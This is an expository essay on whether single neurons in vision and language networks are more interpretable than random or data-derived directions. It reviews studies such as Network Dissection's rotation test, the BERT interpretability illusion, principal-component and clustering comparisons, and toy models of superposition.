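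Now suppose each of 50,000 images contains exactly one feature, always at strength 1, and each feature appears in 25 images. The top 25 images for $v$ then all contain the feature that best matches $v$. If that feature is "white dog", the viewer sees a row of white dogs whether $v$ has an overlap of 0.15 with the feature or points straight at it, with an overlap of 1.

This explanation weakens quickly when images contain several features at once. With 20 active features, the score is a sum of 20 overlaps and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.044 = 0.20$. An image needs a score of about 0.70 to reach the top ten, and the best-matched feature supplies only 0.15 of it. Treating the overlaps as normally distributed gives these expected numbers:

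| Active features per image | Top-ten images that contain the best-matched feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | about 3 |
| 5 | between 1 and 2 |
| 20 | about 1 |

If 20 features are active, any given feature appears in 1% of the whole collection. One in ten of the top images is ten times that share, but a viewer would hardly notice it. So accidental overlap alone produces coherent rows only if a single feature dominates each activation. Real networks may come closer to that than the last line of the table suggests, because features vary in strength and a strong one can dominate an image. Features also occur together (white petals usually come with green leaves), so the top images can share a theme even when no single feature appears in all of them.

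In this model, if the feature directions are random, a neuron's axis $e_i$ overlaps with them no more than a random direction does, typically by 0.044 and at best by about 0.15. The model therefore predicts Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random directions look as meaningful as single neurons. Olah and his co-authors found that random directions looked meaningful less often, which would require features that tend to align with the neuron axes.

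This model may also explain why optimized pictures are a harder test than dataset examples. An optimizer is not limited to combinations of features that occur in photographs. If an image can hold 20 features at strength 1, the highest-scoring image combines the 20 best-matched features. It would score about 2.4, more than three times the score of the tenth-best photograph, and the best-matched feature would contribute only about 6% of that. For a random direction, the optimized picture should therefore mix many unrelated things, even when the top photographs looked coherent.

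### Below the top of the range

Looking at images with middling activations could distinguish an accidental match from a real one. In the version of the model with one feature per image, roughly 1,100 images score between 0.07 and 0.08 on a random direction, which is about half the maximum. These images contain about 43 different features, so ten drawn from this band would typically show nine different things, even though the top-scoring images show white dogs.

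When a direction instead points exactly along the white-dog feature, an image that contains the feature at half strength scores 0.5, while no image containing only another feature, even at full strength, scores much above 0.15. Every image in the middle and upper parts of the range therefore contains a white dog. With 20 active features per image, nearly 300 of the 50,000 images would score above 0.5 without containing the feature, but white dogs would still be far more common among the images above 0.5 than in the whole collection.

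Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested intermediate activations in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In place of a human participant, they used a program that receives a direction's most activating images as references, along with two new images, and picks the new image that most resembles the references. Its accuracy fell as the researchers drew the images from closer to the middle of the activation range. This happened both for neurons and for directions found by clustering activation vectors, though the program was more accurate on the clustered directions at every level of difficulty. The researchers did not include random directions in this comparison, so it does not show whether the meaning of a random direction fades faster than that of a neuron.

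They did test a simple mixed direction, the sum of two neurons. For every pair of neurons in one layer, they added the standardized activations and measured how similar the top five images were. Most sums scored lower than the better of the two neurons, although a good fraction scored higher. The more interpretable a neuron was on its own, the less adding another neuron could improve it. This is a demanding comparison, since even an average mixture would usually score below the better neuron. The similarity score is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. It predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and less well in later layers.

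### The interpretability illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the blinded comparison missing from the 2013 paper, but on a language model. They studied BERT, which represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. For each neuron or random direction, they collected the ten sentences that activated it most. They also collected sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators then judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

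| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random ones, and here random directions did as well as neurons. The samples are small, though, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of about 20 percentage points for either kind. For text, the answer to Shalizi's question is in the last row: at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in just over half of the sets of random sentences. The annotators also differed widely, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

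Bolukbasi and colleagues then changed the dataset. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events and began with a date. On sentences from novels, its top examples described characters taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each dataset alone would have justified a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would be unrelated. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found this effect, which they call an interpretability illusion, equally common for random directions.

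Their explanation has three parts. First, each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences from each dataset come from a different region. A linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy from the sentence vectors alone. Second, sentences that lie close together in the space tend to be similar, so those at the far edge of a region share something even if the direction that picked them out has no meaning of its own. In support of this, the top sentences for directions judged meaningful were closer to being each other's nearest neighbours than those for directions judged meaningless. The difference was significant overall, but not in two of the four datasets individually. Third, annotators see patterns that aren't there.

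The overlap model produces the same illusion through a different mechanism. If a second collection of images contains no white dogs, the top images for the random direction will show the feature that matches it second best, with an overlap of about 0.14 instead of 0.15. The direction's apparent meaning changes completely, but its top score barely changes. For a direction that points exactly along the white-dog feature, the top score would fall from 1 to about 0.15. Comparing top scores across datasets, as well as the images, would therefore help reveal an accidental match.

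BERT also has directions whose meaning does not depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether common words become steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increases. In the Quora questions, this held for 27.8% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs passed the test in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find these directions, because sentences usually involve several concepts and a direction can line up with more than one of them.

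It is unclear how far this applies to image networks. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for similar illusions in images. Szegedy and colleagues could not have found one in their 2013 comparison, because they searched only one collection of images for each network. Images collected for different purposes may also lie in different regions of activation space, so a direction that picks out white dogs in ImageNet could pick out something else in street scenes or medical scans.

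Some of the coherence in top examples may not come from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights can get automated interpretability scores close to those for a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with parts of the dictionary kept random or nearly random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones.

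However, "nearly random" directions can still be partly learned. In one variant, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows an overlap of about 0.6 with a real feature, four times the best accidental match in the model above. In vision, Klindt and colleagues found that even in untrained networks, clustered directions were more interpretable than neurons, so a coherent set of top images is not by itself evidence of something the network learned.

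## Are neurons measurably more interpretable than other directions?

The comparisons so far rely on people judging whether a few images have something in common. In *Network Dissection*, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT replaced most of that judgment with a measurement that a program can apply to any direction. Using images whose contents people had already labelled, they measured how closely the regions that activate a direction match the regions that carry a given label. They then repeated the measurement on random combinations of neurons.

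### Scoring a direction against labelled pixels

The labelled images come from the Broden collection, which merges five earlier datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most images are labelled pixel by pixel, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and his co-authors merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

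For each neuron $k$, the program runs every Broden image through the network and finds the threshold $T_k$ that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the neuron's score for that concept is the intersection over union,

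$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where the sums run only over images that have some label of the same category as $c$. The score is 1 if mask and labels coincide everywhere and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron that scores above 0.04 for at least one concept counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept. The score for a whole layer is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that its neurons detect. Ten dog detectors therefore add only one to the total.

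A cut-off of 0.04 sounds low, but how low it is depends on the size of the concept. The mask covers about 0.5% of the image area by construction, so one can work out how much of it has to fall on the concept:

| Share of the image area that the concept covers | Share of the mask that must fall on the concept |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 12.5% | 100% |

For a concept that covers 0.5% of the area, 8% is about 15 times what a randomly placed mask would achieve, but most of the mask can still lie on other things. So a "lamp detector" in this sense may respond to many things besides lamps. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area can't reach the cut-off unless the neuron is more active than usual in the images that count toward the score. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

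Human raters also checked the labels. They saw the 15 strongest image patches for a neuron and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted the program's label for 71% in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, but for only 37% in the first. They accepted labels written by other people for 91% and 82%, respectively. The measurement is therefore most trustworthy at conv5, where the main experiment took place.

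### The rotation test

A neuron might match a human concept because most directions in activation space do. In that case, any other set of directions would match concepts equally well. Szegedy and colleagues had claimed this, and Bau and colleagues treated it as the default explanation. Alternatively, training might align concepts with individual neurons, in which case mixing the neurons should destroy most of the matches.

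They used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Its conv5 layer has 256 channels, so each position has an activation vector $h$ with 256 entries. They drew a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ uniformly from all rotations of this 256-dimensional space and replaced $h$ with

$$r = Qh, \qquad r_i = q_i \cdot h,$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th row of $Q$. Each $q_i$ is a random direction of length 1, so every new "channel" $r_i$ is the score of a random direction. The test thus compares 256 neurons with 256 random directions that are all at right angles to one another.

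The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by $Q^\top$ recovers $h$ exactly. If the rest of the network first undoes the rotation, its outputs don't change. Any drop in the number of detectors therefore comes only from the choice of axes.

The rotated layer still had some unique detectors, but 80% fewer than the original. That result contradicts the idea that concepts lie along most directions. It is consistent with the impression in *Feature Visualization* that random directions are often interpretable, but less often than neurons.

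The 80% figure is harder to interpret because the number of unique detectors can fall either when fewer directions match any concept or when more directions match the same one. Rotation could cause both. Every rotated direction contains a little of every neuron, so a few neurons with very large activations could dominate many of the new directions.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer by smaller amounts, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of separate rotations in 128 planes, each by its own angle, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies all these angles by $\alpha$. In a random rotation the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the average cosine between a rotated direction and the neuron it started from is about

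$$\frac{\sin(\pi\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

This gives 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.64 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.30 at $\alpha = 0.75$ and 0 at full rotation. The number of detectors decreased as the rotation grew. If concepts lay along most directions, the number would have stayed about the same.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a related scene dataset, and one trained on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both networks, but more in the Places365 one, which they attribute to that network starting with more interpretable neurons.

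They also tested whether a network can learn from rotated features. They froze the Places365 network up to the pooling step after conv5, reset the three fully connected layers above it, and retrained those layers with and without a random rotation of the frozen layers' output. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. Retraining raised this to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

This is roughly what one would expect, since the first retrained layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can undo the rotation. The experiment shows that ordinary training does find weights that do this. The same features can therefore support the same accuracy whether many or few of the axes are interpretable. Batch normalization also seems to reduce the number of detectors, which is relevant to why neurons would be special.

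Zhou and colleagues found more detectors in each of GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 than in AlexNet, but they report the rotation test only for AlexNet, a design from 2012. The missing GoogLeNet result matters most here, because most of the well-known feature visualizations come from that network. The studies of newer networks discussed below compare neurons with carefully chosen directions instead of repeating the rotation.

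### A head detector that wasn't one

For each of five concepts, Zhou and colleagues show the neuron and the rotated direction that detect it best. For most of the five, the neuron has both the higher overlap score and the more consistent top image patches. The exception is heads, where the rotated direction's top patches look highly consistent but its score over the whole dataset is lower than the neuron's.

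A researcher who looked only at the top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would have accepted this direction as a head detector. The overlap model in the previous section produces this pattern, with heads at the top of the direction's range and a mixture of other things below. The score would also be low if the direction missed many heads, because the union in the formula includes every labelled head that the mask leaves out. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the direction responded to other things or missed heads.

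The 2013 observation and the rotation result are partly compatible, because random directions can have coherent top images and still be poor detectors. Judging them only by their top images overrates them. But this explains only part of the disagreement. For most of the five concepts, the rotated directions also had less consistent top patches, which the 2013 claim does not predict. The five pairs are also the best matches from each basis, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron or a typical random direction.

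Coherent pictures of neurons can be misleading too. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) asked people whether optimized images for AlexNet's units looked like familiar objects. They said yes most often for output units, which stand for whole classes (71.2%), while few hidden units were interpretable. An interpretable image also did not mean that the unit was highly selective. People described the image for conv5 unit 183 as "dogs", and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever. But a selectivity measure based on average activations assigned the unit to the class "monitor".

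Raters in the Network Dissection studies could interpret 194 of the 256 units in conv5, which seems to contradict this result, but the criteria differed. A unit that responds to stripes or grass passes if raters can describe its image patches in any words they like, but fails if its synthesized picture has to look like an object.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect. Inputs that activate the neuron less are often very different from the top examples and can't be reliably predicted from them. Network Dissection includes weaker activations than a row of ten top images does, but it still discards the 99.5% of positions where activation is lowest. Its scores therefore compare neurons with random directions only near the top of their ranges, and the comparison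 could come out differently at lower activations.

### Concepts that are not on the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron gets a low score, however clear its meaning, if its concept is missing from Broden. The concepts are also English words, so a direction for a curve of a particular orientation has no label to match. Because the researchers merged position labels, a detector for the left side of a face can count at best as a face detector.

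Szegedy and colleagues' labels for random directions included "white dogs" and "dogs with brown heads". Broden has "dog" and "white" but no combinations of the two. If a direction's mask covered every white dog and nothing else, its overlap with "dog" would equal the white dogs' share of all dog pixels. The direction would count as a dog detector if that share were above 4%, but it would not raise the number of unique detectors if the layer already had a dog detector. A layer with a separate direction for each of twenty kinds of dog would therefore get the same credit as a layer with a single direction for all of them.

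These gaps affect both neurons and random directions, so they could explain an 80% difference only if random directions matched unlisted concepts much more often than neurons do. This is conceivable, because a random direction mixes neurons, and an accidental mixture is less likely to have a one-word name. But "interpretable" would then partly mean matching a concept that people have one word for, and in that sense neurons are more interpretable.

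### Directions chosen from the data

Random directions are a weak baseline because they are chosen without regard to the network or the images. Several groups have compared neurons with directions that an algorithm derives from recorded activations.

Klindt and colleagues did this for an early layer with 256 neurons in their ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each channel's activation over all positions, so every image became one vector with 256 entries. They then applied K-means clustering, which sorts the vectors into $K$ groups of similar vectors and represents each group by its centre. The $K$ centres served as directions. To score a direction $u$, they took the five images $x_1, \dots, x_5$ with the highest projection onto it and averaged their similarity over all pairs,

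$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k),$$

up to a constant factor. The similarity came from LPIPS, a measure that compares two images through the activations of another trained network.

Sets of 128, 256 and 512 clustered directions all scored higher than the neurons. They also scored higher than directions from principal component analysis, two other classical methods and a sparse autoencoder. They averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, where a higher score means more similar images. The units are arbitrary, so the scores rank the methods but don't measure how much difference a person would notice.

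Klindt and his co-authors then split the neurons into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half, and clustered the activations of each half separately. In both halves, the cluster directions were more interpretable than the neurons, and they were about equally interpretable across the two halves. This suggests that neurons with incoherent top images still carry interpretable information together, but that their individual axes are a poor way to read it.

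The clustered directions' advantage in the automated two-choice test was largest when the program measured similarity by colour alone and smallest when it used class labels. Much of the clusters' coherence may therefore come from simple properties of the images, which would be unsurprising in such an early layer. The same analysis of recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys found an advantage at least as large, so the result is not limited to artificial networks.

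These results should be discounted somewhat, because a cluster centre lies, by construction, in the middle of many similar activation vectors. Its top images tend to be close to one another in activation space, and images that are close there tend to look alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same fact to explain why meaningless directions in a language model seemed meaningful. It would also explain why Klindt and colleagues found a gap between clusters and neurons even in untrained networks. The index shows that the clustered directions pick out coherent groups of images, but it can't show that the network uses those directions for anything.

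### Principal components on AlexNet

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020; final version 2025) tested both coherence and use. It compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the same architecture that Bau and colleagues had rotated. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

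For every direction, they chose points along its range and found image patches whose activations come closest to each point. The result is a strip of patches that runs from one end of the direction to the other, whereas the usual method shows only the top. In their user study, 22 participants saw each strip in both correct and shuffled order and picked the version with a coherent transition from left to right. Participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

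This is a different notion of interpretability from the one in Network Dissection. A strip that changes steadily from grass to brick would pass the test even if the direction didn't represent any single concept. Principal components may also have an advantage because they have the largest variance, so the patches along them should differ more visibly and be easier to put in order.

Dey and colleagues also measured completeness, meaning how much of a layer's behaviour a set of directions accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance. Reaching 80% with individual neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance, or 68% of the layer's 4,096. Someone inspecting directions one at a time could therefore cover most of the variation by looking at far fewer components than neurons.

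Neurons could at best have matched the principal components in total variance. If $\Sigma$ is the layer's covariance matrix, the variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$, and no $k$ orthogonal directions can have more total variance than the first $k$ principal components. The size of the gap is the empirical finding, and it shows that the layer's activity is spread over many correlated neurons.

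They also removed directions from the layer one at a time, from highest variance to lowest, and measured how much the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell. In most layers it fell further when they removed principal components than when they removed neurons. This is evidence that the network depends on the information in these components. But removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer eliminates 80% of its variance, far more than removing 42 neurons does. Comparing the two at equal variance removed would better show whether the components matter more than their variance suggests.

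They recommend avoiding neurons as the basis for explanations, but only in "networks like AlexNet". Their online demonstration also shows principal components for two ResNets and a vision transformer, but they report comparisons with neurons only for AlexNet.

### A matched comparison with human participants

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) reports a larger human study on more recent networks. The researchers selected 80 neurons each from a ResNet50 and a VGG16, both trained on ImageNet, and derived one alternative direction for each neuron. To do this, they took the 300 images that activate the neuron most, factored the layer's activations on those images into ten directions without negative entries, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Participants did Borowski and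 colleagues' two-choice task for either neurons or derived directions.

In ResNet50, participants chose correctly 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for the derived directions. But Colin and his co-authors noticed that participants could sometimes solve the task by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, for example, the test image with a monkey is probably the wrong answer, whatever the direction means. The researchers reran the experiment with weakly activating images from the same semantic categories as the strongly activating ones, a control they say worked only partly. The gap widened, with 76.2% correct for neurons and 85.1% for the derived directions. In VGG16, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%.

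They also checked whether the network relies on the derived directions by estimating how sensitive its class scores are to small changes along each one. In ResNet50 the directions mattered about as much as the neurons they replaced, and in VGG16 slightly more. So the derived directions were not easier to interpret merely because the network used them less.

A separate measurement shows how far these directions are from the neuron axes. For a direction $d$ in a layer with $p$ neurons, Colin and colleagues compute

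$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1/\|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\|d\|_2$ is the ordinary length. The result is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for an equal mixture of all neurons. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, an equal mixture of about 195 neurons scores 0.40 and one of about 166 scores 0.45. A random Gaussian vector whose negative entries have been set to zero would also score about 0.46. By this measure, then, the derived directions are spread over the neurons about as widely as random ones that stay within the range of ReLU activations.

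### Random and chosen directions

The studies that favour neurons and those that count against them compare neurons with different directions. Neurons were more interpretable than random directions in the rotation test, but less interpretable than the directions an algorithm chose using the activations in the other three studies. Both results can hold for the same layer.

Random sampling tells us little about the most interpretable directions in a layer, because random directions are very unlikely to land near them. In a layer with 256 neurons, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256} = 0.0625$. A random direction within 60 degrees of a given meaningful one would have a cosine of at least 0.5, which is eight standard deviations above the mean. A layer could therefore contain thousands of interpretable directions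 far from every neuron, and 256 random draws would almost certainly not land near any of them. The poor results for rotated directions are good evidence that AlexNet's neurons are more interpretable than typical directions, but almost no evidence that they are the most interpretable ones.

Directions chosen by an algorithm have their own advantage, because the algorithm often optimizes something close to what the experimenters then measure. K-means groups similar activation vectors and the index is higher for similar images, while principal components maximize variance by definition. The study by Colin and colleagues has less of this problem, since people judged the interpretability and every direction had a matched neuron. But each direction came from the 300 images that most activated one neuron, and Colin and colleagues leave the interpretability of directions learned from a whole layer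 to future work. Their experiments also included no random directions, so they don't show how much more interpretable the neurons or the derived directions were than a typical direction.

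## What makes a basis privileged, and why do features still miss it?

In AlexNet, neurons matched human concepts far more often than random directions did. But in several networks, neurons were less interpretable than directions that an algorithm derived from the activations. The usual explanation is that features tend to form near the neuron axes because the activation function singles those axes out, but many features can't have a neuron of their own because there are more useful features than neurons.

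### Linear layers have no special axes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged if something about the architecture makes its directions special. Their main example is an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. Without something like this, the coordinates are arbitrary. They reserve the word "neuron" for the directions of a privileged basis.

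To see why they are arbitrary, take a network of two linear layers, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, with the activation vector $h = W_1 x$ in between. Choose any rotation $O$ and write

$$f(x) = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x .$$

A second network with weights $OW_1$ and $W_2O^{-1}$ gives the same output for every input, but its activation vector is $Oh$. A picture of "neuron 1" would differ between the two networks although they compute the same function, so the function alone doesn't make the first coordinate special.

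### A ReLU breaks the symmetry

Now put a ReLU between the two layers. Let $R(x,y) = (-y, x)$, a rotation by 90 degrees, and take $h = (1,-1)$. Rotating first gives $Rh = (1,1)$, which the ReLU leaves alone:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Rh) = (1,1).$$

Applying the ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, which then rotates to

$$R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = (0,1).$$

The results differ, so undoing the rotation after the ReLU doesn't restore the original network.

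No other matrix would work either. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ pass through the ReLU unchanged, so they stay distinct in the original network. Rotation turns them into $(-1,1)$ and $(-2,1)$, and the ReLU maps both to $(0,1)$, so no later layer can recover the difference.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices $A$ pass through a ReLU, meaning that some matrix $B$ satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ah) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for every $h$. These matrices reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. The researchers also proved that if every such matrix maps a finite set of rays from the origin to itself, each ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction, so the ReLU singles out only the neuron axes.

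They tested this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer's values just before the ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated and froze successive layers of a similar network. Retraining could not recover the lost accuracy, and the drop was about as large as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

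This is compatible with the retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which a rotated AlexNet layer supported almost the same accuracy as the original. They rotated the layer's output after its ReLU, where the next weight matrix can undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the values before the ReLU, where the axes matter because the network applies the nonlinearity along them.

### Does the ReLU explain why neurons are interpretable?

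The argument so far is about what a network can compute. To connect it to interpretability, Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test from *Network Dissection* on three networks. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to its input and then applies a ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 without that final ReLU, and the third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function after the addition. Rotation did not reduce the fraction of interpretable units in the second and third networks.

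This is the most direct evidence that the activation function gives neurons their advantage, because the second network differs from the first mainly in lacking a ReLU. But it only concerns the gap between neurons and random directions, which could close because neurons get worse or because random directions get better.

Two networks trained from different random weights end up with neurons that match only in part, even after reordering, so the ReLU does not fully determine where features go. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared pairs of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they resembled each other more in the neuron basis than after one was rotated, and that the resemblance fell gradually as the rotation grew. But when Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of two such networks as closely as possible, the correlation between paired neurons hardly changed as they widened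 the networks up to 32 times. In all but the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched worse than untrained ones.

These findings are compatible. Neuron axes agree across networks more than arbitrary axes would, but far from perfectly. Either the networks learn partly different features, or they spread the same features over their neurons in different ways.

### Superposition and neuron 4e:55

Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether features line up with it, but doesn't guarantee that they do. The standard example of misalignment is the polysemantic neuron 4e:55, which is neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e. The ReLU acts on it as on any other neuron, but its optimized pictures in *Feature Visualization* show cats, foxes and cars, so its axis isn't the direction of a single feature.

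A case in the same network suggests how such neurons arise. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in mixed4c that cleanly detects cars by looking for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons, many of which mainly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition. They argue that it frees neurons for other uses, and that later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

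A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition, as the LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents exactly two features, along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so there are too few perpendicular directions for each feature to have one. To find the features, researchers have to look for more directions than the layer has neurons, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

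### Why sharing a dimension pays

A small calculation shows what a network can gain. Suppose two independent features each appear in a fraction $p$ of images, with strengths uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the network has only one dimension to store them in. If it stores the first feature and always guesses zero for the second, the expected squared error is $p/3$.

The other option is to store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exact unless both features are present, which happens in a fraction $p^2$ of images, and the expected squared error is $p^2/3$. For features that appear in 5% of images, sharing the dimension reduces the error by a factor of 20.

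Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem. The network compresses a vector of features $x$ to $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

When a model with two dimensions had to represent five features that were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When the features were rare, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

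The compressed layer in this network has no privileged basis, because the output depends only on $W^\top W$, which does not change if $W$ is rotated. To create one, a second version applies a ReLU to the layer, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, with ten features and five neurons. In this version, features lined up with neurons. When features were common, neurons tended to represent one each. As features became rarer, more neurons had to represent several, and one network could contain both kinds of neuron.

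This result has two caveats. The pictures show the best of 1,000 training runs per setting, although typical runs often gave similar solutions. Also, the ReLU on the hidden layer doesn't help with this task, so the network tends to bypass it, for example with positive biases that keep the neurons in the ReLU's linear range. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a task that requires the ReLU, computing absolute values with $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and features again aligned with the neurons.

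### Near the axes but not on them

In the toy networks with superposition, a feature typically corresponds to a small set of neurons. This could explain both results from comparing neurons with other directions. Suppose a feature activates $k$ neurons equally in a layer of 256. The feature's direction then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of those neurons' axes, but typically only about 0.06 with a random direction.

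| Neurons that share the feature | Cosine with one of their axes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.20 |

Even when a feature is spread over 25 neurons, its cosine with each of their axes is about three times its cosine with a typical random direction. Neurons would therefore do better than random directions, but an algorithm that finds the feature's own direction, or comes close, would do better still.

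Suppose four neurons represent six features, one for each pair of neurons. Neuron 1 belongs to three pairs and responds equally to all three features, so a visualization of it could show any of them or a mixture, as with 4e:55. The direction $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ scores 1.41 for its own feature, 0.71 for the four features that share one neuron with it, and 0 for the feature that uses the other two neurons. A visualization of this direction should mostly show its own feature, with some interference from the four that overlap with it.

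### Which features end up together

The calculation above assumed that features are independent, but in photographs fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occur together take perpendicular directions if there are enough dimensions. If there aren't, they sit side by side, and with even fewer dimensions the network merges them into one direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. This fits the example of the car feature that shares neurons with dog features, because features that seldom appear together interfere with each other least.

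Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this picture is incomplete for realistic data, because overlap between features can help. They trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, so the words are the features. The reconstruction of word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i \Big),$$

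where $w_i$ is the direction of word $i$ and the sum is the interference from all the others. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct.

The word directions formed clusters of related meaning, and the twelve months formed a circle. The clusters were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but came back at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They explain that the clustered arrangement needs smaller weights. If the network keeps every feature separate and filters out the interference, its squared weights have to add up to roughly the number of features, but if it relies on correlations, they add up to only the number of dimensions.

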